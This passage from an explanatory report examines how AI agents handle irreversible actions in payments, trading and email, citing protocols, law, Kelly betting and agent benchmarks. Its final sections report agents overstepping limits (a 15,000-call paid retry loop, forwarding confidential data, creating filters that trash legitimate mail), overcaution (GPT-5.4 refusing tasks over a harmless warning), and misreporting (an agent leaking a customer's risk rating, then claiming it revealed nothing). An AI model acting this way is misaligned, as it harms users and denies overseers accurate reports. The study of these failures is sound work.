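6. After the blockchain confirms the payment, the server delivers the forecast.

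Both sides take a risk, because the server does the work before it has the money and the agent pays before it has the forecast. If the server crashes or its owner is dishonest, the agent may get nothing. It can replan and buy the forecast elsewhere, but it has to pay again.

Whether a payment can be taken back matters little when payments are tiny. According to Li and colleagues, x402 processed more than 100 million payments worth $24 million in its first seven months, or about 24 cents each. If 3% of sellers failed to deliver, the average loss would be less than a cent per payment. On a $400 room, the same failure rate would mean an average loss of $12, which could easily justify a slower or more expensive way to pay.

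Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad (2026) make a similar distinction in *Agentic Settlement Protocol*. They consider x402 the right design for buying data and computing, but not for flights, repairs or physical goods, which cost more and which customers often cancel.

### Escrow and delayed capture

Several newer designs give stablecoin payments something like a hold on a card payment. The money goes into escrow, where neither side can freely spend it until certain conditions are met. Coinbase and Shopify introduced an escrow program in 2025, and the Agentic Settlement Protocol adds rules for coordinating it with a seller's booking or ordering system.

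Suppose an agent puts $400 into escrow for the hotel room. The protocol's operator, a company that runs the process, captures the money for the hotel once the booking system shows a confirmed reservation. Before then, the operator can void the hold and return the money. If the hold expires before the operator captures the money, the buyer can reclaim it without the operator's help. After capture, the operator can send a full or partial refund until the refund window closes.

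Timing can still cause a loss. If the escrow expires before the hotel's own hold on the room, the buyer might reclaim the money and keep the room. If the room's hold expires first, the buyer's money may be stuck after the room has gone to someone else. The protocol therefore sets a last time for confirming the purchase, with a safety margin before the buyer can reclaim the money:

$$M = T_s + T_i + T_f + \delta$$

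Here $T_s$ is the longest time the operator needs to send the capture, $T_i$ the time until it enters the blockchain, $T_f$ the time until it is final, and $\delta$ the possible difference between clocks. If these add up to two minutes and the buyer can reclaim the money at 14:00, the hotel has to confirm by 13:58. The escrow program rejects any capture based on a later confirmation.

The buyer still has to trust the operator, which could capture the money even if the hotel never confirmed the room. A refund also depends on the seller's rules, so capturing the payment for a nonrefundable room may still be a dead end. Mohammadkhani and colleagues work for XDC AI, which would be the operator in their planned version. They have published a design rather than results from a running system.

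*TessPay* (Goenka, Pathak and Asthana, 2026) proposes holding money in escrow until the seller's agent supplies proof that it did the task, such as an order receipt. A402, by Li and colleagues, ties payment more closely to delivery. The buyer's side signs a payment that becomes valid only with a secret number, and secure hardware ensures that the seller can complete the payment only by doing the work and delivering the result. The prototype took about 0.35 seconds per request, which could be fast enough for small purchases.

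| Design | If the seller never delivers | If the agent ordered the wrong thing |
|---|---|---|
| Simple x402 payment | The money is gone unless the seller returns it | The same |
| Agentic Settlement Protocol | The buyer reclaims the money when the hold expires | The operator can void the hold; after capture, the seller's refund rules apply |
| TessPay | The money stays in escrow | The seller gets paid unless the required proof would reveal the mistake |
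| A402 | The payment doesn't become valid | The seller gets paid |

Protection against a dishonest seller therefore doesn't let the buyer undo a purchase. If an agent buys a forecast for Paris, Texas, instead of Paris, France, A402 ensures that the forecast for Texas arrives and that the payment is final. *SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, likewise lists misuse under valid authorization as a separate problem from payments that aren't tied to the service.

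### When replanning pays twice

Replanning usually helps an agent recover from a failure, but with payments it can cause a loss. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 payments of $200, and for 50 of them the connection times out before a confirmation arrives. The agent assumes these payments failed and sends them again. If 25 of them had already gone through, it overpays by $5,000.

If retries can also time out and the agent keeps trying until it gets a confirmation, the average rises to about 26 duplicates. The number could be far higher if the timeouts have a common cause. A fault that blocks every confirmation but lets every payment through would make the agent pay the same bill until it stopped trying or ran out of money.

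An agent that assumes the more likely explanation can still pay twice. If only five of 50 timed-out payments had gone through, the agent would be right to think that each one had probably failed. But if it retried all 50, it would duplicate five payments and send $1,000 too much.

The cost of the duplicate payments depends on how much of the money is returned. Suppose each refund request takes $10 of someone's time. If the agent paid by card and every seller refunds the second payment, 25 duplicates cost $250. If the agent used instant transfers and only 20 of the 25 recipients return the money, the total is $1,250, including the money the other five keep.

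An idempotency key prevents the duplicates in the first place. An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once:

$$f(f(s)) = f(s)$$

Before the first attempt, the agent gives the payment a unique label, called a key, and sends the same key with every retry. The payment company stores the key with the result. If a request with that key arrives again, the company returns the stored result instead of charging the customer a second time. The agent can therefore retry safely without knowing what happened to the first request.

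The key has to identify the payment the agent means to make, not each attempt. An agent gets no protection if it creates a new key after every timeout, or if it crashes, forgets the old key and later finds the bill apparently unpaid. Building the key from the invoice number solves this and also helps if two agents try to pay the same invoice. A bill paid in installments needs a different key for each one. The payment company also has to remember old keys for longer than the agent might keep retrying.

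Agent payment systems can include this protection from the start. In the Agentic Settlement Protocol, the key is a hash, a short code computed from the buyer's signed authorization. Putting the same authorization into escrow a second time has no effect. But if the agent signs a new authorization with a later deadline, the hash changes and the system treats it as a new payment. In Zhang and colleagues' account of agent payments, a stable request identifier comes before authorization, so every later step can refer to the same obligation.

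### A $50,000 loop

An idempotency key doesn't prevent repeat charges when every retry is a new purchase. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, recounts a case from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's security company. A financial services firm used an agent to find and correct errors in its accounts. The agent came across a corrupted empty value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to fix the record, making more than 15,000 paid calls to online services in under an hour. With no attacker involved, it ran up a bill of about $50,000 and disrupted live business transactions.

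Each call cost only about $3.33, so no single call was a serious loss. The agent's mistake was to keep retrying as if another attempt might work. The corrupted value was still there each time, so the fairness assumption didn't hold.

Suppose an agent starts with a 90% belief that an error is temporary, and that each retry of a temporary error has a 50% chance of working. After $n$ failed retries, its belief that the error is temporary should be

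$$b_n = \frac{0.9 \times 0.5^n}{0.9 \times 0.5^n + 0.1}$$

| Failed retries | Belief that the error is temporary | Chance that the next retry works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 45% |
| 3 | 53% | 26% |
| 6 | 12% | 6% |
| 10 | 0.9% | 0.4% |

If asking a person to fix the record costs $50, another $3.33 retry is worthwhile only if it has at least a 6.7% chance of working. The agent should therefore stop after six failures, having spent $20. A planner that always assumes the next call will work keeps retrying, because it doesn't learn from earlier failures.

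A spending limit gives some protection even if the agent's beliefs are wrong. Churchill recommends checking a total budget and a maximum call rate before every paid action. If the action would exceed either one, the agent is stopped and a person is alerted. With a $200 budget, the loop would have ended after 60 calls. An alert based on the bill may come too late. According to InfoQ (2026), a call appears in Amazon's cloud logs within minutes, but its cost appears in the billing data a day later.

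A budget wouldn't have made the agent's changes to the accounts safe, though. The agent could write directly to the billing databases, so even a loop that stayed within budget could have disrupted transactions. Churchill suggests letting such an agent propose corrections for someone else to apply.

### What the law covers

An agent may also buy the wrong thing without any technical failure. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) explains that an agent can't bear legal responsibility under existing US law, so the customer, the seller, the bank or the agent's developer has to take the loss. Bramwell (2026), in *Can You Get Your Money Back*, calls the legal protections "murky".

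US law protects consumers mainly against payments they didn't authorize. The Truth in Lending Act, for example, limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use of a credit card to $50. But a customer who asks an agent to buy shoes has authorized it to shop, even if it picks the wrong size. If a customer gives someone a card or password, Regulation E, the federal rule for debit cards and bank transfers, generally treats that person's payments as authorized until the customer tells the bank to stop them. How far this applies to software is unsettled.

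US credit card customers can also dispute charges for goods that never arrived or weren't what the seller agreed to supply, normally within 60 days of the statement. That doesn't help if the seller sent what the agent ordered. Federal law gives no general right to return an online purchase, so the customer depends on the store's policy.

The United Kingdom's Consumer Contracts Regulations let customers cancel most online purchases of goods within 14 days after delivery without giving a reason. EU countries have similar rules under the Consumer Rights Directive. Because customers don't need a reason, it shouldn't matter whether they or the agent made the mistake.

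| Wrong purchase | United States | United Kingdom, Germany and France |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shoes in the wrong size | The store's return policy | A right to cancel within 14 days of delivery |
| Shoes made to order | The store's return policy | Usually no right to cancel |
| A hotel room for the wrong date | The hotel's cancellation policy | The hotel's cancellation policy |

An agent ordering ordinary shoes in Germany could therefore plan on the most likely outcome, because a mistake usually costs no more than return postage. It should check the date with the customer before booking a nonrefundable room in any of these countries.

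When a refund depends on what the customer authorized, someone has to prove what that was. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper allowed. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a standard for recording such permission, keeps separate signed records of the customer's goal and spending limit, the agent's selection, and the charge. In a dispute, these records can show what information each party had, but Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) warns that they don't help when an agent buys something the customer didn't approve.

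The records' value as evidence also depends on how exact the instructions were. If the customer asked for "running shoes under $100" and the agent bought the wrong size for $80, the records would show that it followed its instructions. If the customer had specified the size, the records would show the mistake, and the agent could have checked its selection against the request before paying.

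## Can a trading agent plan on its most likely forecast?

A trader who buys a share at $100 and sees it fall to $80 can't get a refund, because the purchase went through as ordered. Selling now would only make the loss final. The main protection is to decide beforehand how much to buy. Doubling a position doubles the profit if the forecast is right and the loss if it is wrong, so every trade is a risk-reward trade-off. Unlike the van company, which had only two routes to choose from, a trader can choose how much risk to take.

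### A coin that wins 60% of the time

Suppose an agent starts with $100 and can bet any part of it on heads, with a coin that comes up heads 60% of the time. If the agent wins, it gets back twice its stake, and if it loses, the stake is gone. It can bet as often as it likes, including with its winnings.

A planner that assumes the most likely outcome expects heads, so it bets all its money on every flip. Ten wins in a row would turn $100 into $102,400, but the chance of that is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Otherwise the agent loses everything, and replanning can't help because it has no money left to bet.

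Using the probabilities doesn't necessarily change the choice. If the agent stakes a fraction $f$ of its money, each bet multiplies its expected wealth by

$$0.6(1+f) + 0.4(1-f) = 1 + 0.2f$$

Expected wealth is largest at $f = 1$, so a planner that maximizes it also stakes everything. Expected wealth then grows by 20% per bet and reaches $619 after ten bets, but only because one run in 165 ends with $102,400.

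Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, maximized the long-run growth rate instead. After $W$ wins and $L$ losses, the agent has $100(1+f)^W(1-f)^L$ dollars. In a long series it wins about 60% of its bets, so the logarithm of its wealth grows by an average of

$$g(f) = 0.6\ln(1+f) + 0.4\ln(1-f)$$

per bet. This is largest at $f = 0.2$, where wealth grows by about 2% per bet. For any even-money bet with a winning probability $p$ above one half, the best fraction is $2p - 1$.

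| Share staked each time | Long-run growth per bet | Typical (median) wealth after 100 bets | Average wealth after 100 bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% | $450 | $724 |
| 20% | 2.0% | $749 | $5,050 |
| 40% | −0.2% | $78 | $220,000 |
| 100% | Total loss | $0 | $8.3 billion |

A few very lucky runs give an agent that stakes 40% a large average. In a typical run, the agent loses money even though the coin favors it.

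Kelly chose the logarithm because logarithms add up over repeated bets, so the law of large numbers applies to them. In an endless game, the Kelly bettor is certain to eventually overtake anyone who always stakes a different fraction, and then stay ahead. Kelly accepted that if the game stops after a set number of bets, the best stake depends on how the gambler values a fortune compared with being broke.

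Kelly also described a gambler who may bet one dollar a week but may not reinvest the winnings. This gambler should bet the whole dollar every week, as a nominal-outcome planner would. So whether the coin is probabilistically interesting depends on the objective as well as the probabilities. The nominal-outcome planner makes the best choice if the goal is the highest expected wealth or if the stake is a fixed dollar, but the worst possible choice if the goal is long-run growth.

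### How borrowing creates a dead end

An agent that always stakes a fifth of its money never reaches zero if money is infinitely divisible, as Breiman assumes in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games*. Borrowing removes this protection. Leverage is the size of a position divided by the trader's own money behind it. With $1,000 and leverage of 5, a trader holds $5,000 of an asset, and a 20% fall in its price wipes out the $1,000.

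The lender steps in before that. When the trader's own share of the position falls below a set minimum, a broker may demand more money, which is known as a margin call. If the trader doesn't pay, the broker sells the position. Cryptocurrency exchanges usually sell it automatically, which traders call liquidation. With a minimum of 5%, a position with leverage of 5 is liquidated after its value falls by about 16%.

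Suppose a price goes from $100 to $80 and then to $110. A trader who didn't borrow makes 10%. A trader with 5x leverage is liquidated on the way down, losing nearly all the money backing the position, and misses the recovery even if they correctly forecast $110. If the whole account backed the position, the trader is bankrupt. This dead end was avoidable, because a smaller position would have survived the dip.

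Kelly's rule doesn't forbid borrowing. Suppose an asset either rises or falls by a fraction $v$ in each period, and rises with probability 0.6. A position of $f$ times the trader's money then gains or loses $fv$, so growth is highest when $fv = 0.2$, or

$$f = \frac{0.2}{v}$$

If prices move by 4%, the best leverage is 5. If they move by 20%, the best leverage is 1, meaning no borrowing. A trader with leverage of 5 would then lose everything the first time the price fell. The most likely outcome is a rise in both cases, so a nominal-outcome planner can choose which way to bet but has no reason to choose different sizes.

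### Agents that kept half their money in cash

Early tests suggested that language models trade fairly cautiously. *STOCKBENCH* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 models $100,000 each to trade 20 large US stocks over 82 trading days in spring 2025, without borrowing. Their average returns ranged from −2.8% to 2.5%, compared with 0.4% for buying equal amounts of every stock and holding them. The models' maximum drawdowns, or largest falls from a peak, were between 11.2% and 14.9%, all smaller than the passive portfolio's 15.2%.

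Chen and colleagues took this as a sign that the agents could manage risk. But the agents started with only cash, while the passive portfolio was fully invested from the first day. Anyone who holds some cash loses less when prices fall, with or without skill.

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, November 2026) presents a benchmark that measured how much the agents invested. It replayed three periods of the US stock market and showed each headline only after the minute it was published. Many earlier tests matched news to prices by date, which lets an agent trade at the afternoon's closing price on news from that evening. With this mistake, a simple rule for trading on company announcements appeared to earn 0.32% per trade. When the trades were instead made at the next opening price after the news, the rule lost 0.07%.

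Six small and mid-sized models from four companies made 91 runs. Each agent started with $100,000, chose among 56 large stocks after every fifth trading day, and couldn't borrow or bet on falling prices. These are the results of the runs in which the stocks' names and dates were hidden:

| Period | Return of an S&P 500 fund | Models' average returns | Average share of money in stocks |
|---|---|---|---|
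| 2026, rising market | 12.1% | −0.6% to 8.1% | 57% |
| 2022, falling market | −18.6% | −8.4% to 1.4% | 44% |
| 2020, crash and rebound | 17.2% | 0.9% to 25.4% | 49% |

All six models beat the market in 2022, mainly because they held less of it. After Wang subtracted what each run had earned from its exposure to the market and to broad types of stock, no run had a statistically significant gain left.

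In a smaller study with nine stocks and funds, Wang told three models that they could hold positions worth up to twice their money. None of them borrowed, and their positions averaged 47% of their money. The highest figure in any run, 125%, came from price changes between decisions.

But the agents weren't cautious throughout. They had 69% of their money in stocks at the market's peak in February 2020, 14% at its low in March, and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the rebound. Two of the models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash, entered the crash with 90% in stocks and lost 16.6% on the way down, about half the market's loss. This pattern would fit an agent that plans on its latest forecast and replans after each fall. It would also fit one that weighs risks and cuts its holdings as they rise, since the agents could see a measure of expected market swings.

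Instructions strongly affected how much was invested. After Wang added a rule to GPT-5.6 Luna's prompt to hold at least 30% cash when the market looked uncertain or risky, the share in stocks fell by 30 percentage points and the maximum drawdown fell by 9. A rule to keep half the money in cash at all times cut the maximum drawdown by 18 points. This second rule raised returns by 24 points in 2022 but lowered them by 25 in 2020. None of the rules Wang tested on this model improved its choice of stocks.

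### Agents that borrowed five to one

Agents on a cryptocurrency platform behaved very differently. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, September 2026) is a record of two groups of agents. The researchers work for DX Research Group, the laboratory that built both systems.

The first system, DX Terminal Pro, ran for 21 days in February and March 2026, with 3,505 accounts that users funded with real cryptocurrency. About every five minutes, a Qwen model could wait or trade any of 12 memecoins, tokens that people buy and sell mostly for speculation. Each trade cost 2.3%. The median account ended with about 49% of its starting value, and 16% made a profit. Users together withdrew 92% of what they had deposited, so the typical account did much worse than users as a whole.

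These thousands of bets were not independent. At one point, 1,544 accounts bought the same token within an hour. Agents that react to each other's trades can also move the price against themselves, so the risk of a position depends partly on what the other agents do.

The later platform, DXAP, lets agents use leverage. They trade perpetual futures, contracts that follow an asset's price and have no expiry date. Most accounts held $10,000 of simulated money and traded at live prices. Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 completed positions from June and July 2026 into six equal groups by how much the price had been moving. Three of the groups show the pattern:

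| Price movement before the trade | Median leverage | Median position | Liquidated | Median return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calmest group, 0.3% an hour | 5 | $3,500 | 0.7% | −0.11% |
| Third group, 0.7% an hour | 5 | $5,000 | 4.6% | −0.45% |
| Wildest group, 1.8% an hour | 5 | $5,000 | 4.3% | −0.98% |

Prices moved 5.7 times as much in the most volatile group as in the calmest. If the chance of being right was the same in both, then by the Kelly calculation above, leverage should have been 5.7 times lower in the most volatile group. But the median leverage was 5 in all six groups.

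Only 3.2% of positions ended in liquidation, but those positions accounted for 74% of gross losses. An agent that planned on the most likely outcome of each trade would therefore have ignored most of its potential losses. A liquidation didn't usually bankrupt the account, because the exchange could take only the money put up for that position. For a $5,000 position with leverage of 5, that is $1,000, or a tenth of the starting balance.

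Users largely determined the leverage. Each step up on a five-point risk setting raised leverage by about 0.4, and when users named a figure in their instructions, the agents followed it closely. Agents set to buy assets that were already rising and to trade at the highest frequency held only about 11% of positions but accounted for 128 of the 205 liquidations.

Barton and colleagues also tried making agents calculate how far the price could move before liquidation. The agents did so in 45% of the turns in which they opened a position, and then chose the same position sizes as before. An automatic order to close each position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have worked better, improving the average result by 0.39% per position, mostly by preventing the largest losses. The agents would still have lost money overall.

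Simulated trading makes these results look better than they would have been with real money. The platform charged nothing for holding a position overnight and always filled orders at the current price. It also let losses grow about twice as large as the real exchange would have before liquidating the position.

### Knowing Kelly's rule and following it

Unlike these studies, *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) told its agents to maximize long-run growth. Five models bet on the 2023–24 English Premier League season, with five runs per model. The agents had decades of match data, built their own forecasts and bet at real bookmakers' odds, which included a margin of about 5.3%. They had to place at least one bet on every match day, but it could be as small as a penny.

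All five models lost money on average, from 8% for GPT-5.4 to 90% for Kimi K2.5. Six of the 25 runs lost everything. Nearly every model mentioned Kelly's rule in its reasoning, but nine runs used no principled way of setting stakes. In seven, the agent wrote code for Kelly's rule and then never used it. One Kimi run had a correct formula but kept failing to call the betting tool properly, and ended up accidentally staking 98% of its remaining money on a single match.

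Even a correct formula needs good forecasts. If an agent sets its stakes by its own probabilities $p(x)$, the odds imply probabilities $q(x)$, and the true ones are $p^*(x)$, its money grows at the rate

$$\sum_x p^*(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

This is positive only if the agent's probabilities are closer to the truth than the bookmaker's. On the bets they placed, all five models' forecasts were less accurate than the odds. The best stake was therefore close to zero, and in one run GPT-5.4 worked this out and switched to penny bets for the rest of the season.

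Suppose an agent believes that a fair coin has a 60% chance of heads. If it stakes 20% of its money on each bet, as Kelly's rule recommends, it loses about 2% per bet in the long run, as much as it would gain if its belief were right. If it stakes 10%, it loses only 0.5% per bet and would still gain 1.5% if its belief were right. For this reason, professional gamblers often stake only part of what Kelly's rule recommends. Claude Opus 4.6, which never lost everything, also staked less than the rule recommends.

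A maximum stake outside the model's control would have stopped the accidental bet. Such limits seem to be rare in research systems. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, checked the code of seven published trading agents and found that none enforced a stop-loss or position limit outside the language model.

### Does caution mean that an agent weighs its losses?

The agents that kept half their money in cash avoided ruin, but that doesn't show they compared possible gains and losses. An agent that did so would invest less when the possible loss grew and would ignore changes that had nothing to do with risk. On DXAP, leverage stayed the same when prices became more volatile. In 38 of 43 pairs of runs on otherwise identical data in Wang's benchmark, the agents took on more market exposure when they could see the stocks' real names and the dates. Their caution clearly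 depended on how Wang presented the task, though this doesn't prove it was just a habit, because a model may know from a company's name that it is stable.

It is also hard to tell whether holding 50% in cash was a good decision. The best amount depends on the investor's objective, and the standard prompt told the models to manage a portfolio without giving them one. *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (Haghani and Dewey, 2017) puts the historical return on US stocks at a little over 5% a year after inflation, with a standard deviation of about 15%. A year in which stocks are equally likely to gain 20% or lose 10% has roughly these properties. With those odds and free borrowing, an investor who wanted the fastest growth would hold 2.5 times their money in stocks.

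With that much leverage, the 2020 crash would have cost about 84% of the account, and a broker would probably have sold the stocks before the loss got that large. The two-outcome model leaves out crashes, which are the main reason not to borrow. An agent that refuses to borrow may have taken crashes into account, or it may never borrow unless someone tells it to.

There is some evidence that models do respond to risk. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) asked six models to rate the danger in a situation and then choose how much risk to take in three tasks: flying a drone, sorting emergency patients and investing money. The models generally chose more cautiously when they rated the danger higher. Five of the six also kept the same order from most to least cautious in all three tasks. The exception, Grok 4, was the boldest with the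 drone and the most cautious in the other two.

This suggests that most models have a typical level of caution, which they adjust when a situation looks dangerous. But Sun and colleagues compared the choices with the models' own danger ratings, not with the best choice for known odds and payoffs, so a model could pass this test by following a rule of thumb. The typical level also isn't fixed. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (Cho, Bae and Kim, 2026) found that GPT, Gemini and Llama gave different answers to a standard questionnaire for investors, and that all three changed their answers when told to play a person of a certain age, wealth or experience.

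Profits are a poor guide to how an agent handles risk. In Wang's benchmark, two runs of the same model that differed only in random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 studies that tested trading agents in real or simulated markets and found that only 47 reported transaction costs.

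The 60% coin would test this more directly. An agent that wanted the fastest growth should stake 20% of its money on that coin, 2% if the chance of heads were 51%, and nothing if the coin were fair. If it could bet only a fixed dollar each week, it should stake the whole dollar at both 60% and 51%. An agent that was cautious out of habit would probably stake similar amounts each time.

Haghani and Dewey tried the 60% version on 61 people, mostly finance students and young professionals. Each had $25, half an hour and a maximum prize of $250. Betting a steady 10% to 20% of their money on each flip would have given them a 95% chance of reaching the maximum, but only 21% reached it, and 28% lost practically everything. Their average bet was 15%, within that range, but 18 of them bet all their money on a single flip at some point, so an agent's average position is a poor measure of its risk of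 ruin.

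## Can an agent undo a message it has sent?

An email agent that archives the wrong message can still move it back to the inbox a year later. But if it sends a message to the wrong person on Gmail, the sender has at most 30 seconds to stop it. Both actions take one step and usually go well, so a planner that considers only the most likely outcome treats them alike.

### What Gmail can undo

| Action | How to undo it | Time limit | What stays afterwards |
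|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Mark the message as unread | None | The agent has seen the contents |
| Drafting | Edit or delete the draft | Until someone sends it | Nothing |
| Archiving | Move the message back to the inbox | None | Nothing |
| Deleting | Take the message out of the trash | 30 days | Nothing, if someone restores it in time |
| Sending | Press "Undo" | 5 to 30 seconds | After that, the recipient's copy |
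| Forwarding | Press "Undo" | 5 to 30 seconds | After that, the recipient's copy, often with attachments |

Archiving is the safest way to clear an inbox. According to Google's *Archive Gmail messages*, an archived message stays under "All mail" and returns to the inbox if someone replies to it.

A deleted Gmail message stays in the trash for 30 days unless someone empties the trash sooner, according to Google's *Delete or recover Gmail messages*. On a work account, an administrator then has another 25 days to restore it, though Google's *Restore a user's permanently deleted email* says this doesn't work for deleted drafts or for messages deleted from the spam folder. These periods are short for mail that people rarely look up. If someone takes 90 days on average to notice that a message is gone, the calculation used for database backups gives a 28% chance that they notice within 30 days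 and a 46% chance within 55.

Whether an agent can recover a deleted message depends on how it deleted it, as with the storage volume at Railway. Gmail's programming interface has one command that moves a message to the trash and another that deletes it immediately. Google's *Method: users.messages.delete* warns that the second cannot be undone and recommends the trash instead. The user can block the second command in advance by granting the agent a permission that lets it read, write and send mail but not bypass the trash.

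Permissions give less protection against unwanted sending. The Gmail permission for managing drafts also allows sending, and so does the narrowest permission that lets an agent file messages. A user who wants to approve every outgoing message therefore needs a control outside Gmail, such as a program that accepts the agent's drafts but blocks its requests to send.

Gmail users can choose a cancellation period of 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds, according to Google's *Send or unsend Gmail messages*. The University of Michigan's *Recall an Email with Undo Send* states that there is no way to recall the message after that. The Undo button is part of Gmail's website and app, so an agent that sends mail through the API shouldn't count on it.

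Suppose it takes ten minutes on average to notice a wrong address. A 30-second undo window catches about 5% of such mistakes, and a 5-second window catches less than 1%. Holding all outgoing mail for an hour would catch more than 99%. An agent might find the mistake within 30 seconds by rereading its message, but it could do that just as well before sending.

### Correcting a message and taking it back

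Suppose an agent tells five colleagues that a meeting starts at two when it starts at three. A second message fixes the mistake if they read it before two. But if the agent tells them what another colleague earns, a second message can't make them forget it.

Let $K_t$ be the set of things a reader has learned by time $t$. If the reader forgets nothing, the set can only grow:

$$K_t \subseteq K_{t+1}$$

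A sender who gives the wrong meeting time can correct it with another message, which adds the right time to the set. But if the sender wants the reader not to know a fact $x$, disclosing $x$ is a dead end in planning terms, because the goal is unreachable once $x$ is in the set.

Some disclosures can still become harmless. If an agent emails a password or exposes one in a shell, the owner can change it, which makes the old one useless. A company's profit figures stop being secret when it publishes them. But a patient can't change a disclosed medical diagnosis the way an owner can change a password.

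Gmail's confidential mode seems to give senders longer to undo a message, though recipients can still take screenshots or photographs of it (Google, 2019). Google's *Protect Gmail messages with confidential mode* says that the sender can withdraw access at any time and that recipients get no option to forward, copy, print or download the message. The sender has to choose this mode before sending and can't combine it with scheduled sending, which would leave time to cancel the message.

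Withdrawing access therefore helps only if nobody has opened the message yet. Suppose the agent withdraws access after ten minutes, and each recipient has a 10% chance of opening the message by then. With one recipient, the secret is safe 90% of the time. With 50 recipients who act independently, it is safe only about 0.5% of the time, because $0.9^{50} \approx 0.005$.

### Sorting, answering and forwarding

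When an agent sorts a mailbox, archiving messages is safer than deleting them and has almost no drawback. Suppose the agent goes through 1,000 old messages and wrongly treats five as junk. If it archives them, the user can find all five by searching. If it deletes them from a personal account, and the user takes 90 days on average to notice that each one is missing, three or four will be gone for good. Archiving frees no storage space, but that matters only if the mailbox is nearly full. Because the user can recover archived messages, an agent that only archives can plan on the most likely outcome.

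A reply to a routine question is also usually low-risk. Suppose a shop's agent answers questions about opening hours and gets 2% wrong. Each correction costs $5 in staff time, while having a person approve a draft costs $1. For 100 questions, corrections cost $10 and approvals cost $100, so the agent should send its answers without approval. This assumes that corrections arrive before anyone makes a wasted trip.

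But the same kind of question can lead to a permanent loss if the agent looks up the answer in confidential records. If a customer asks about a late delivery, the order record may also hold the supplier's prices. If revealing those prices would cost the shop $2,000, the $1 approval is worthwhile whenever it removes a risk of more than 0.05%. The shop could also let the agent see only the delivery date, which takes some work to set up but adds no cost per message.

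Forwarding a document to a mailing list usually calls for a check, because the file may have confidential notes on its last page and the list may include people outside the company. A leak is a non-trivially avoidable dead end, like deleting the folder that might have held live data, because the agent could first read the file and look up the list's members. If the check costs $5 and a leak would cost $50,000, the check is worthwhile if the chance of a leak is above 0.01%. Sharing a link that only named people can open takes a little more effort and lets the sender withdraw access later, but that doesn't help if someone has already read the file.

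### Agents in simulated offices

*ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on imitations of Gmail, Slack, and Google's calendar, documents and file storage. It compared each service's database before and after a task, so scores depended on what the agent did, not what it reported. Of the 44 tasks, 24 tested safety. On these, an agent scored below zero if it did irreversible harm, such as forwarding confidential data, and zero if it did nothing.

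All six models ran on OpenClaw, a program that connects a language model to a user's accounts and computer. With instructions for using the services and a list of safety and working rules, they got these results:

| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Safety tasks with a harmful action | Safety tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63% | 23% | 50% |
| GLM-5 | 60% | 23% | 48% |
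| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 10% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56% | 13% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53% | 7% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 39% | 23% | 26% |

Flash-Lite did worse in Google's own agent program, Gemini CLI, where it caused harm in 33% of safety runs. The differences between the top five models were not statistically significant. Opus's 23% rate, for example, could be anywhere from 8% to 40%. GPT-5.4's rate was low partly because it refused some tasks after misreading a harmless warning.

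Without the instructions and rules, the models on OpenClaw completed at most 8% of ordinary tasks and did harm in at most 4% of safety runs, mostly because they hadn't worked out how to use the services. Since the safety tasks were meant to provoke mistakes, agents probably do less harm in ordinary office work. Newer models may also do better.

In the mail tasks, some agents considered whether the content was sensitive but not whether the recipients should have it. When asked to pass on a project update, they removed the budget figures but still sent the message to outsiders, or copied in addresses that an attacker had planted.

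No model in any configuration solved an ambiguous mailbox cleanup task. In another cleanup, Opus created more than 23 filters that would send future mail from legitimate companies such as Stripe to the trash. A filter like this does more damage the longer it goes unnoticed. If the user finds it after 90 days, only the last 30 days of trashed mail can be recovered. Gmail has a separate permission for changing filters, which an agent doesn't need if it's only tidying an inbox.

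Safety rules helped some agents but could also mislead them. On Gemini CLI, the rules cut Flash-Lite's rate of harmful runs from 48% to 33%. One rule required agents to treat email contents as data rather than instructions, to protect them from planted commands. In one run, Sonnet read a genuine email from the legal department that said to check a review document before changing any contracts. Sonnet recognized the warning but dismissed it because of this rule and changed all five contracts.

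Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, looked for data leaks in 12 everyday office and customer-service tasks with no attacker. The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea each built their own version of the test and ran the same three unnamed models. Agents did everything correctly and safely in 15% to 58% of runs, depending on the model, task set and version.

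In one task, agents had to send welcome emails to new employees. In a few runs, the agent guessed an employee's address instead of looking it up, and six of those emails went to a shortened version of the company's domain. The agent planned on the most likely address when it could have checked the real one. A thirty-second window to cancel an email wouldn't help such an agent, because it has no reason to think the address is wrong.

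Another task was much like the late-delivery question, but the simulated customer was pushy and also demanded the supplier's name and prices. In Singapore's version, two of the models met every requirement for a correct answer in all ten runs, but neither was fully safe in any of them. The third was safe in all ten and lost only a few points for correctness, so it was possible to help the customer without leaking information.

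In a refund task, an agent reminded itself not to reveal a customer's internal risk rating. It then pasted the rating into its message to the customer and afterwards reported that it hadn't revealed anything. A user who trusted that report would have had no reason to look for a leak.

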